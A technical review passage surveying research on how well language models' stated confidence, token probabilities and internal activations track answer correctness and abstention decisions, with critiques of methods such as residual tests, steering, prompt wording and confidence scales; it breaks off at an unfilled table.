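| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: decision | Token probabilities: correctness | Token probabilities: decision |
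|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across both benchmarks, the gap for class-based stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. The gap for token probabilities tended to be smaller, ranging from −0.06 to 0.14 with a median of 0.02, though it was sizeable for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. In the reasoning models, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly all its ratings were close to the top of the scale.

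The phase 2 prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The models abstained much more often with this warning. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers with it and 35% without it. Without the warning, the gaps for stated confidence were still positive in nearly every combination. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to commit to its answer much more closely than it tracks the chance that the answer is right.

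### Could a truthful signal produce the same gap?

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states a confidence of 0.8 for 50 answers and gets 40 right, and 0.6 for another 50 and gets 30 right. It abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.7, so its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. For correctness, the AUROC is only 0.62, because many of the 0.6 answers are right and some of the 0.8 answers are wrong. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.38, even though the model's stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. A positive gap therefore can't show that stated confidence contains anything else.

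Kumaran sets out two accounts of stated confidence. On the truth-only account, it is the model's evidence that the answer is right, plus noise. The truth-plus-commitment account adds a component unrelated to correctness. On both accounts, the model abstains when the total falls below a threshold.

To decide between them, Kumaran used token probabilities as a stand-in for the evidence. For each model and benchmark, Kumaran fitted a line predicting stated confidence from token-probability confidence and kept the residual, which is the stated confidence minus the line's prediction. If the line predicts 0.80 and the stated confidence is 0.95, the residual is 0.15. Kumaran argues that on the truth-only account the residual is pure noise and should predict neither correctness nor the decision.

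The residual of class-based stated confidence, meaning the part that token-probability confidence missed, predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of token-probability confidence that stated confidence missed predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69). Kumaran also removed the effect of question difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered each SimpleQA question correctly over 20 runs, and this hardly changed how well the residual predicted decisions.

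This is good evidence that the ratings and the decisions share something that the token probabilities lack, but it doesn't rule out the truth-only account as Kumaran defines it, in which the model compares its stated confidence, including any noise, with the threshold. If noise raises the confidence in an answer from 0.65 to 0.75 and the threshold is 0.70, the model commits because of the noise. The noise then predicts the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern that was supposed to identify a separate commitment component.

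The effect can be large. If evidence and noise both follow a normal distribution and the threshold sits at the median, the noise alone predicts the decision with:

AUROC = 0.5 + (2 ÷ π) × arcsin(√(s ÷ 2))

where s is the share of the variance in stated confidence that is noise. If s is a half, the AUROC is 0.83. To reach the observed median of 0.64, s needs to be only about a tenth. Real decisions follow stated confidence less strictly than this, so the true share would have to be larger, but the residual test can't tell noise of this kind from a readiness to commit.

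"Noise" may be a misleading word for it. The rating and the decision come from separate prompts, and these models ran without random sampling, so whatever the two share must be stable. They might share a consistent misjudgement. For example, a model that overrates its knowledge of 1970s football might both state high confidence in its answers on the subject and commit to them. Those ratings would still be estimates of correctness, but inaccurate ones. This distinction hardly matters to a user, because part of the stated number is uninformative either way, but it matters more to a developer deciding whether to improve the model's estimates or train it to report something else.

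Ties in stated confidence also push down the residual's AUROC for correctness. Models reuse a few confidence values, and among answers with the same stated confidence, subtracting the fitted line gives higher residuals to those with lower token probability. This is a problem because Kumaran treats the AUROCs below 0.5 in several combinations as strong evidence against the truth-only account.

Gemma 4's numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro are an extreme case, because 98.6% of them were 100. The residual had an AUROC for correctness of 0.215, close to 1 minus the token probabilities' own AUROC of 0.80. Since the ratings hardly varied, the apparent reversal came from the token probabilities. Class-based ratings also contain many ties, so their median of 0.49 is probably somewhat too low. The same distortion lowers the residual's AUROC for the decision, so Kumaran's main positive result may be understated.

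### Reading and steering Gemma's activations

Kumaran next trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its SimpleQA answer, before the model had seen the phase 2 prompt. A probe for whether the model would later commit or abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. At the last token of the question, before any answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Results for Gemma 3 were similar. Gemma's decision was therefore largely predictable before it was asked to decide, but most of the signal appeared only after it had answered.

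The correctness probe and Gemma 4's token probabilities both had an AUROC of 0.66. The probe therefore gives no evidence that the model contains much information about correctness beyond what its token probabilities show. A more complex probe might find more.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations. The vector was the average difference between the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran removed the component that pointed in the same direction as a matching vector for token probabilities, then added the remainder at the end of the phase 2 prompt. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often, and steering towards high confidence made it abstain slightly less often. The decrease could only be small because the model normally abstained on only about 15% of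 questions. The vector for token probabilities, with the stated-confidence component removed, also changed how often the model abstained.

The two directions had opposite effects, so the steering probably didn't just disrupt the model. Activity linked to stated confidence, and not to token probabilities, seems to be able to influence the decision. But a mistaken estimate of correctness would also influence the decision, so steering doesn't show what that activity represents. The result also comes from only one model. In Gemma 3, the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and Kumaran did not try to separate them.

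### How closely the two signals agree

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, examined how closely stated and internal confidence agree. They tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two free-form tasks. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. For classification, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

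The researchers averaged each signal over all the questions in a setting, meaning one combination of task, model and prompt. Across settings, the two signals' averages had a correlation of 0.48. Within a setting, the correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135. Both figures compare the two confidence signals with each other, not with correctness. If each signal had a correlation of 0.3 with correctness, the correlation between the two could still be anything from −0.82 to 1.

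The correlation of 0.48 largely reflects a difference between instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, and base models, which have not. Instruction-tuned models had higher averages on both signals. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned models.

Averaging also hides the variation between questions. *Causal Evidence* reports a nearly perfect correlation of −0.97 between GPT-4o's confidence and its error rate after sorting the answers into bins. Binning hides the overlap in confidence between right and wrong answers, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer.

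Zhang and colleagues link the weak agreement between stated and internal confidence to a lack of spread. Many instruction-tuned models gave their answers probabilities close to 1 and rated their confidence in nearly all of them near the top of the scale. The two measures tended to correlate more strongly in settings where the ratings varied more. In the 14-billion-parameter base models, for example, the standard deviation of the ratings fell from 1.23 points in Qwen 2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen 3, and the average correlation for the family fell from 0.34 to 0.22. More varied ratings also tended to lie further from the internal probabilities, so greater spread improved the agreement in ranking but worsened the agreement in value.

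Stated confidence that agrees with internal confidence isn't necessarily well calibrated. Across questions, the two were slightly more correlated in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.17 against 0.12, a difference that could be due to chance), but the instruction-tuned models' stated confidence had a clearly higher expected calibration error (0.29 against 0.19).

The correlations varied more on the free-form tasks, where Zhang and colleagues compared the ratings with semantic entropy over five sampled answers, reversing its sign so that higher meant more confident. For the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions, but from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage in a conversation. The average of 0.135 is therefore a poor guide to any particular task. Kumaran's four models that answered directly, most of them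 larger, had rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.39 between class-based ratings and token probabilities.

### What prompts changed

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt would bring stated and internal confidence closer together. Their prompts for base models included two worked examples, each with a confidence score. Scores that were close but different, such as 5 and 6, worked best. Two identical scores led the models to repeat themselves, and very high scores pushed most ratings to between 8 and 10. The researchers chose the scores for their main experiment partly because they produced high correlations on three of the eight tasks, so the reported agreement may be slightly too high.

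In another experiment, they put a sentence or two of criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the task. One of the irrelevant lines was "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." The results, averaged over three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and the eight classification tasks, were:

| Text added | Average rating (0 to 10) | Correlation with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
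| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant text | 8.65 | 0.18 |

All three additions raised the ratings and weakened their link with the internal signal. Oddly, criticism made the models more confident, but the effect of irrelevant text suggests that much of the change had little to do with the attitude expressed. The researchers also told the models to make their ratings reflect the softmax probabilities from their final layer, but this had no significant effect on either measure.

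Asking a model for its confidence might change its internal confidence, so the team repeated the tasks without asking. Accuracy didn't change. Without the request, the average probability in base models rose from 0.57 or 0.60, depending on the prompt, to 0.62, while instruction-tuned models showed no significant change. The effect is small, but it means that stated and internal confidence aren't fully independent when a model gives its answer and its rating in one reply.

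Even a weak signal can help. Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was 73.1% accurate, and weighting each vote by a rating from 0 to 10 raised accuracy to 78.3%. This was a small test of one model, and asking for a rating may also have changed the answers.

### Components that raise stated confidence

If the internal signal varies from question to question and the ratings stay high, something inside the model may be pushing the ratings up. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for it in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They took questions the model had answered wrongly and made a second version of each transcript in which the right answer replaced the model's own. They then compared how strongly the model favoured high ratings in each version:

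preference for high ratings = mean score of six high ratings (70 to 99) − mean score of six low ratings (0 to 30)

The scores are the raw values that the model converts into token probabilities. The researchers focused on cases where inserting the right answer made the model much less confident. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference, then checked the leading components by replacing their activations.

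A small group of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the preference for high ratings. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two sets. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference. Further tests with substituted answers indicated that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. This suggests that they produce a high rating once the transcript contains an answer.

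This conclusion is limited because Zhao and colleagues left out the wrong answers for which inserting the truth raised confidence. Any components that make stated confidence respond to correctness would be most active in those cases, so the search could easily have missed them.

The team then weakened the ten leading components while the model rated its answers. For Llama on one set of factual questions, replacing their activations with an average cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. This greatly improved calibration, but not necessarily discrimination. A model that is right 20% of the time would get almost the same scores, 0 and 0.16, by always stating 20% confidence. With roughly that accuracy, always stating about 80% would give scores close to the original ones. The intervention may therefore have done little more than replace one nearly constant rating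 with a lower, nearly constant one.

A gentler intervention, subtracting half of an "overconfidence" vector, gave a better Brier score (0.146) despite a higher ECE (0.063), so some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones probably remained. These components are a plausible cause of overconfidence in small models, but they explain less about why ratings fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

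### Acting on internal confidence

A model may use its internal confidence even if it reports that confidence badly. In *Causal Evidence*, Kumaran et al. gave GPT-4o the same SimpleQA questions twice, the second time with abstention as a fifth option, which it chose for 56.6% of them. Its token-probability confidence from the first round was a better predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and each additional 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. But confidence alone left much of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of the share explained) of only 0.106.

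To test whether confidence affects abstention, the team steered Gemma 3 towards lower or higher confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered as far as possible towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered as far as possible towards high confidence. In a statistical breakdown, changes in the probabilities of the options accounted for 67% of this effect, and a change in how the model turned a given confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

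The steering clearly worked, but it is less certain why. The team built the vector from the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option, so part of the vector may encode a tendency to choose "abstain" rather than confidence. The breakdown has the same weakness, because it counts a rise in the probability of abstaining as a change in confidence, and that rise is almost the same as the decision to abstain. The later steering of Gemma 4 is better evidence that confidence affects the decision, because Kumaran took those vectors from prompts with no abstain option.

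The team also told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Both the threshold and the model's internal confidence affected how often it abstained. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma 3, so they generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The wording of a request can therefore affect whether a model acts on its confidence.

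Acting on confidence doesn't guarantee good decisions. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, which raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Kumaran's phase 2 data let us compare such decisions directly with the confidence signals, because a choice to commit or abstain is a confidence signal with two levels. Its AUROC for correctness is 0.5 plus half the difference between the abstention rates for wrong and right answers. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 withheld 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.51. GPT-4o withheld 84.6% and 65.1%, for an AUROC of 0.60. Token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.66 for Gemma 4 and 0.74 for GPT-4o. A yes-or-no decision can't carry as much detail as a graded signal, but Gemma 4's decisions reflected almost none of the available information about correctness.

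The reasoning model GPT-oss-120B was more selective on MMLU-Pro, where it withheld 29.2% of its wrong answers and only 3.3% of its right ones. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 for correctness, so a stricter confidence threshold would have withheld more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

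## How the question about confidence changes the answer

Researchers who measure a model's confidence must choose a scale, decide when to ask, and write a rule that extracts a number from the reply. Each choice can change the result, often more for one model than another, so part of an apparent difference between two models may come from these choices.

### The same questions under five prompts

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited small open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their main analysis covers five instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks. They asked every question in five ways: with a plain instruction, with the instruction moved ahead of the question, with three worked examples, with a changed output format (on reasoning benchmarks, a request to think step by step), and with no explicit instruction. Each combination of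 model, benchmark and prompt had 500 questions. After each answer, they made a second call asking the model for its confidence as a decimal between 0.0 and 1.0. In a separate run, they asked for a percentage instead.

On MMLU-Pro, all five models had low accuracy and high stated confidence. The table gives their overconfidence in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Overconfidence, decimal request | Overconfidence, percentage request |
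|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 78 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 71 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 67 | 65 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 61 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 60 | 32 |

Stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than token-probability confidence on the same questions. When accuracy is this low, confidence can far exceed it. On the four easier benchmarks, the ECE of stated confidence was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than that of token probabilities.

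All five models were overconfident with either request, but how they compare with each other is less certain. Phi-4-mini and Llama were less than a point apart with the decimal request but 38 points apart with the percentage request. The models' reactions to the wording may not explain all of this change, because Karmakar and Chatterjee averaged only over prompts for which they could read a confidence value in at least 80% of replies. Three of Llama's prompts met that threshold in the decimal run, but only one did in the percentage run.

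### Replies without a readable number

The share of replies with a readable confidence number depended heavily on the prompt. When Mistral 7B classified the sentiment of film reviews after a plain instruction, only 0.2% of its replies to the confidence request contained a readable number. When the earlier question had no explicit instruction, 98.8% did, even though the confidence request was identical. Asking for a percentage raised the 0.2% to 32.4%, and the share on school science questions from 20.6% to 77.6%. The follow-up call allowed only eight tokens, so a reply that opened with a full sentence may have been cut off before the number.

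Karmakar and Chatterjee set the 80% threshold because the readable replies in a cell may not represent the rest. Moving it to 70% or 90% changed a model's average overconfidence on MMLU-Pro by at most two points. A worst-case calculation also suggests that missing replies can't explain the overconfidence. If a fifth of Phi-4-mini's replies were unreadable and all of them would have stated 0%, its mean stated confidence would fall from about 90% to 72%, still 43 points above its accuracy.

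Missing replies can distort the measured link between confidence and correctness more. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 60 of the 70 at a confidence of 0.9 were right and 20 of the 30 at 0.7 were right, which gave an AUROC of 0.625.

- If the ten wrong answers at 0.9 are unreadable, AUROC rises to 0.875.
- If half the answers at 0.7 are unreadable, ten of them right and five wrong, it falls to 0.595.
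- If all the answers at 0.7 are unreadable, it falls to 0.5.

In the first two cases, 90% and 85% of replies are readable, so both would pass the 80% threshold, which limits how many replies can go missing but not which ones.

Replies don't seem to go missing at random. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of yes-or-no judgements, a script could not classify 28.4% of replies from Qwen3 30B and 22.3% from Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.05% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The first two models often gave conditional replies such as "This depends on". If models reply this way when they are least sure, dropping these replies removes the low end of the confidence range. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found more unreadable replies on trials the model got right (18.8%) than on those it got wrong (10.1%), although differences between models may explain part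 of that gap. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that disturbing models' internal computations more strongly made unreadable reports more common.

Filling in the missing values also requires assumptions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) counted failed replies as wrong answers and set the missing confidence either to the model's average for that language or to 100%. ECE rose by 0.029 or 0.039 in African languages and by 0.051 or 0.056 in English, so including the failed replies changed the difference between the two by about 0.02. Neither method recovers the confidence the model would have stated.

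Signals also differ in how often they fail to give a readable confidence value. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) could not extract one from 27.3% of replies on a 0–100 scale or from 12.8% on a two-level scale. The rate was 0.01% for P(True), which requires no written number. If each signal's AUROC is calculated only from its readable replies, the signals are being compared on different sets of answers.

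### Whose answer the model is rating

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) placed the same answer in either the user turn or the assistant turn of a chat and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The paper tested six open-weight models and asked for confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were, on average, when the answer appeared in the assistant turn, as the model's own.

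| Benchmark | Measure | P(True) | Percentage | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Confidence | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| | ECE | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Confidence | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Confidence | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| | ECE | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.080 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on MMLU, where its ECE was 0.077 to 0.113 higher for answers framed as its own. The researchers call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would instead raise confidence in the user's answers.

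The MMLU figures need some care because the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so most of the model's "own" answers were ones it would not have chosen, and three quarters were wrong. Confidence across the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged roughly 198% to 315%, depending on the request, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. When confidence is too high almost everywhere, lowering it reduces ECE by about the same amount, as happened with percentages and labels. The GSM8K and TruthfulQA tests used one answer per question, which is closer to how people use these models, and the effects there were mostly smaller. The wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so moving the answer to the user's turn may not account for the whole effect.

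Presenting an answer as the user's instead of the model's own can change which of two models is better calibrated. When the models rated answers as their own in percentages, Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.414 on MMLU, well below Qwen3 30B's 0.676. When the same answers were presented as the user's, Qwen had the lower ECE, at 0.329 compared with Llama's 0.394.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* gave five models correct trivia answers in two accepted forms, such as a standard name and an alias. Stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form. Across four datasets, it was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for another model's plausible wrong one. Changing the form of a correct answer could therefore change stated confidence more than replacing it with a wrong answer.

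### Scales, labels and when to ask

Models asked to state their confidence on a 0–100 scale use few of the 101 values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. The models also followed unusual scales poorly. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside it.

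Dai and Wang recommend a 0–20 scale. In all seven models they tested for this, it gave a higher "metacognitive efficiency" than 0–100, by 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and up to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B. However, they calculate both parts of this ratio from the confidence values, so it differs from the efficiency Fleming and Lau describe. The ratio also depends on a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95 for high confidence. On a scale from 60 to 100, a reply of 95 becomes 0.875 after rescaling, which is below both cut-offs. This rescaling may explain part of the sharp decline they report on that scale. The advantage of 0–20 is plausible, but a comparison of AUROCs would be better evidence for it.

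How well labelled classes work depends on when the model is asked for one. Cacioli gave seven small models 524 trivia questions. When the models were asked for their confidence as a percentage, an average of 91.7% of readable replies were at 95 or above, and AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Cacioli then tried ten labelled classes, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The models had to classify how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, but this instruction was in the system prompt, before they had answered anything. Many of them may have returned a class without answering the question.

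A similar request works much better once there is an answer to rate. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12 with the same kind of ten-class scale. The models and questions differ, so this doesn't show that classes work better than numbers. In Kumaran's experiments, neither format was consistently better.

Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a confidence rating in the same reply as the answer had only a small effect on internal confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested this more directly by keeping each answer fixed and removing the confidence request from the prompt. The request raised the answer's average token probability from 0.66 to 0.73 but changed its AUROC by only 0.002. A probability threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore fail with the other, even though the ranking of answers hardly changes.

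Some rewordings of the confidence question matter less, at least in stronger models. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar confidence requests on 100 questions and found that the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. A correlation of 0.84 still leaves about 30% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that larger models gave more stable confidence across different requests.

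### Reading probabilities instead of words

Token probabilities avoid the problem of unreadable numbers, but they depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token-probability confidence for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.568 when the researchers measured it after the bare question, and 0.757 when they measured it after the prompt that had produced the answers. Either signal can therefore look better, depending on which text comes before the answer. Most of the improvement came from instructions such as "Give ONLY the guess".

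For questions with fixed options, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that rescaling the option probabilities to add up to 1 changed a cell's ECE by 0.149 on average. The effect was largest, at 0.247, when the prompt contained worked examples. Some of the difference arose because they used one rule to identify the model's answer and another to grade it. With a single rule, the overall average was 0.114. (Worked examples can shift stated confidence as well, as Zhang and colleagues found.)

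In *RAMP*, Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether particular objects appeared in photographs and read the answers in two ways. The first compared the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no". The second added the options "A. yes" and "B. no" to the prompt and compared the probabilities of the letters. In both cases, confidence was the larger of the two probabilities after rescaling.

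| Model | Accuracy, words | Accuracy, letters | ECE, words | ECE, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8% | 51.6% | 0.221 | 0.409 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 82.2% | 60.0% | 0.093 | 0.238 |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4% | 66.0% | 0.061 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2% | 87.0% | 0.065 | 0.050 |

For one photograph without a couch, SmolVLM-256M gave "yes" a probability of 0.001 when the researchers took it from the answer words and 0.882 when they took it from the option letters. In an earlier run, swapping the two options reversed the model's answer to 401 of 500 questions, so it usually chose the same letter regardless of what the letter stood for.

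Much of the rise in ECE for the two SmolVLM models accompanied a fall in accuracy. TinyLLaVA's accuracy also fell by 16 points, but its ECE rose by only 0.023, so its confidence must have fallen too. Discrimination changed less than calibration in the earlier runs. AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.61 for SmolVLM-256M, and by about 0.02 for TinyLLaVA and Qwen. All these models are small, and the most accurate was the least affected, so larger models may be less sensitive to the choice.

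### Reasoning before the answer

Written reasoning usually moves the probability of the final answer towards 1, as it did in Kumaran's reasoning models. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to answer MMLU questions either directly or after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in every model, and by more for wrong answers than for right ones. This may be partly because right answers already had high probabilities and less room to rise.

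Reasoning also changes which answers a model gives, so Fu and colleagues looked separately at questions where the model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions was identical, so any change in ECE had to come from confidence. ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. On the full set of questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell slightly because reasoning also made it more accurate.

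The probability rises because the model computes it after reading its own reasoning. Its probability of answering B, before it has written any reasoning, is an average over everything it might write:

P(B | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(B | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model reaches answer B in seven out of ten chains of reasoning and then gives B a probability of 0.99. In the other three, it reaches C and gives B a probability of 0.01. The overall probability of B is about 0.70, but a researcher who reads the token probability after one chain that leads to B will see 0.99. That reading leaves out the uncertainty about which chain the model would write, though repeated sampling can recover it.

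Researchers could instead average the token probabilities over the whole chain, but *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what this average measures is chain length.

Stated confidence may not suffer in the same way. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than comparable models without reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can raise confidence faster than accuracy, but only for small models on problems designed to mislead them. The meaning of the stated confidence also depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the problem, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether its particular answer is right.

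Reasoning can also interfere with grading. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their five main models to reason about school science questions, measured accuracy fell to between 10% and 20%. Their script accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter, but the models often put the letter inside a sentence. A more flexible rule gave accuracies of 47% to 71% on the same replies. For the same answers and stated confidence, a model's overconfidence would have appeared tens of points higher under the first rule than under the second.

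## The link across model families, sizes and training methods

The best evidence about differences between models comes from studies that use the same prompts and grading rules for every model, because changing either can change how two models compare. In the largest such study, Tao and colleagues compared 80 models, with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each model gave one reply per question, with a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers took three measures of confidence from each reply: the stated number, the average token probability and hedging confidence. To measure hedging confidence, they removed the number and had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick judge how certain the wording sounded.

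With the same questions and prompt, how well stated confidence tracked correctness depended heavily on the model, with AUROC ranging from about 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79.

### Why hedging confidence did best

Averaged over all the models, hedging confidence had the best AUROC and ECE, each by roughly 10%. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models that can answer with or without long reasoning.

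| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| 4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.743 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 |
| 32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 41.5% | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| 4B, reasoning | 76.6% | 0.165 | 0.783 | 0.808 | 0.787 |
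| 8B, reasoning | 84.0% | 0.073 | 0.764 | 0.785 | 0.765 |
| 32B, reasoning | 84.1% | 0.099 | 0.733 | 0.791 | 0.726 |

Hedging's advantage over stated confidence comes mostly from weak models. For several of the strongest models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC. Tao and colleagues suggest that hedging did better on small models because they often ignored the instructions or left out any hedging, and the judge gave low confidence to such replies, many of which were wrong. If so, the judge was detecting failures to follow instructions more than expressions of doubt.

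The judge may also have recognised some wrong answers. Its input included the question and the model's explanation, and Llama 4 Maverick itself answers 78.7% of the benchmark correctly. Tao and colleagues tested the judge on statements it couldn't check, such as "their boss owns a blue car", so the test couldn't show whether knowing the right answer affected its scores.

Kumaran found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence in models that answer directly. That study used the probability of the chosen option, while Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole reply, so their measure depends largely on how predictable the explanation was. Their measure still beat hedging confidence in six of the eight Qwen3 models that used reasoning. The overall averages also cover different sets of models, because Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o-series provided no usable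 token probabilities.

Other features of the study limit how far its ranking generalises. It uses a single multiple-choice benchmark, and 29 of its roughly 80 entries are versions of Qwen3. The researchers also discarded an average of 17% of replies because they could not extract an answer or a confidence. Newer models have replaced all the leading ones in the comparison.

### Size

Larger models had lower ECE, but much of this improvement seems to come from their higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For Qwen3 without reasoning, that sum is between 0.90 and 0.93 at every size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the models apparently stated about 90% confidence whatever their size.

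The effect of size on discrimination depends on the signal. The AUROC of stated confidence rose up to 8 billion parameters and then levelled off, while the AUROC of hedging confidence fell. Tao and colleagues also measured sampling agreement, using ten extra replies per question. Its AUROC rose from 0.63 in the smallest model to 0.82 in the 32-billion-parameter one, well above the other three signals. The larger models therefore contained information about their likely errors that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

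Other studies find that model size has small or inconsistent effects. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured confidence from the probabilities of answer options, or of "Yes" when they asked a model whether its answer was correct. Averaged over seven tasks, AUROC was 0.806 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.810 for a 30-billion-parameter one. For Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, it rose from 0.749 at 4 billion parameters to 0.786 at 12 billion. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that discrimination did not change systematically from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-4.1, although it compared the best scoring method for each model, which could hide a difference. On medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models were more accurate but no better calibrated.

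In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. They report that the larger model in each generation had the lower (better) Brier score. But that score depends heavily on accuracy, so the last two columns below compare each model with a forecast that always states the model's overall accuracy as its confidence.

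| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
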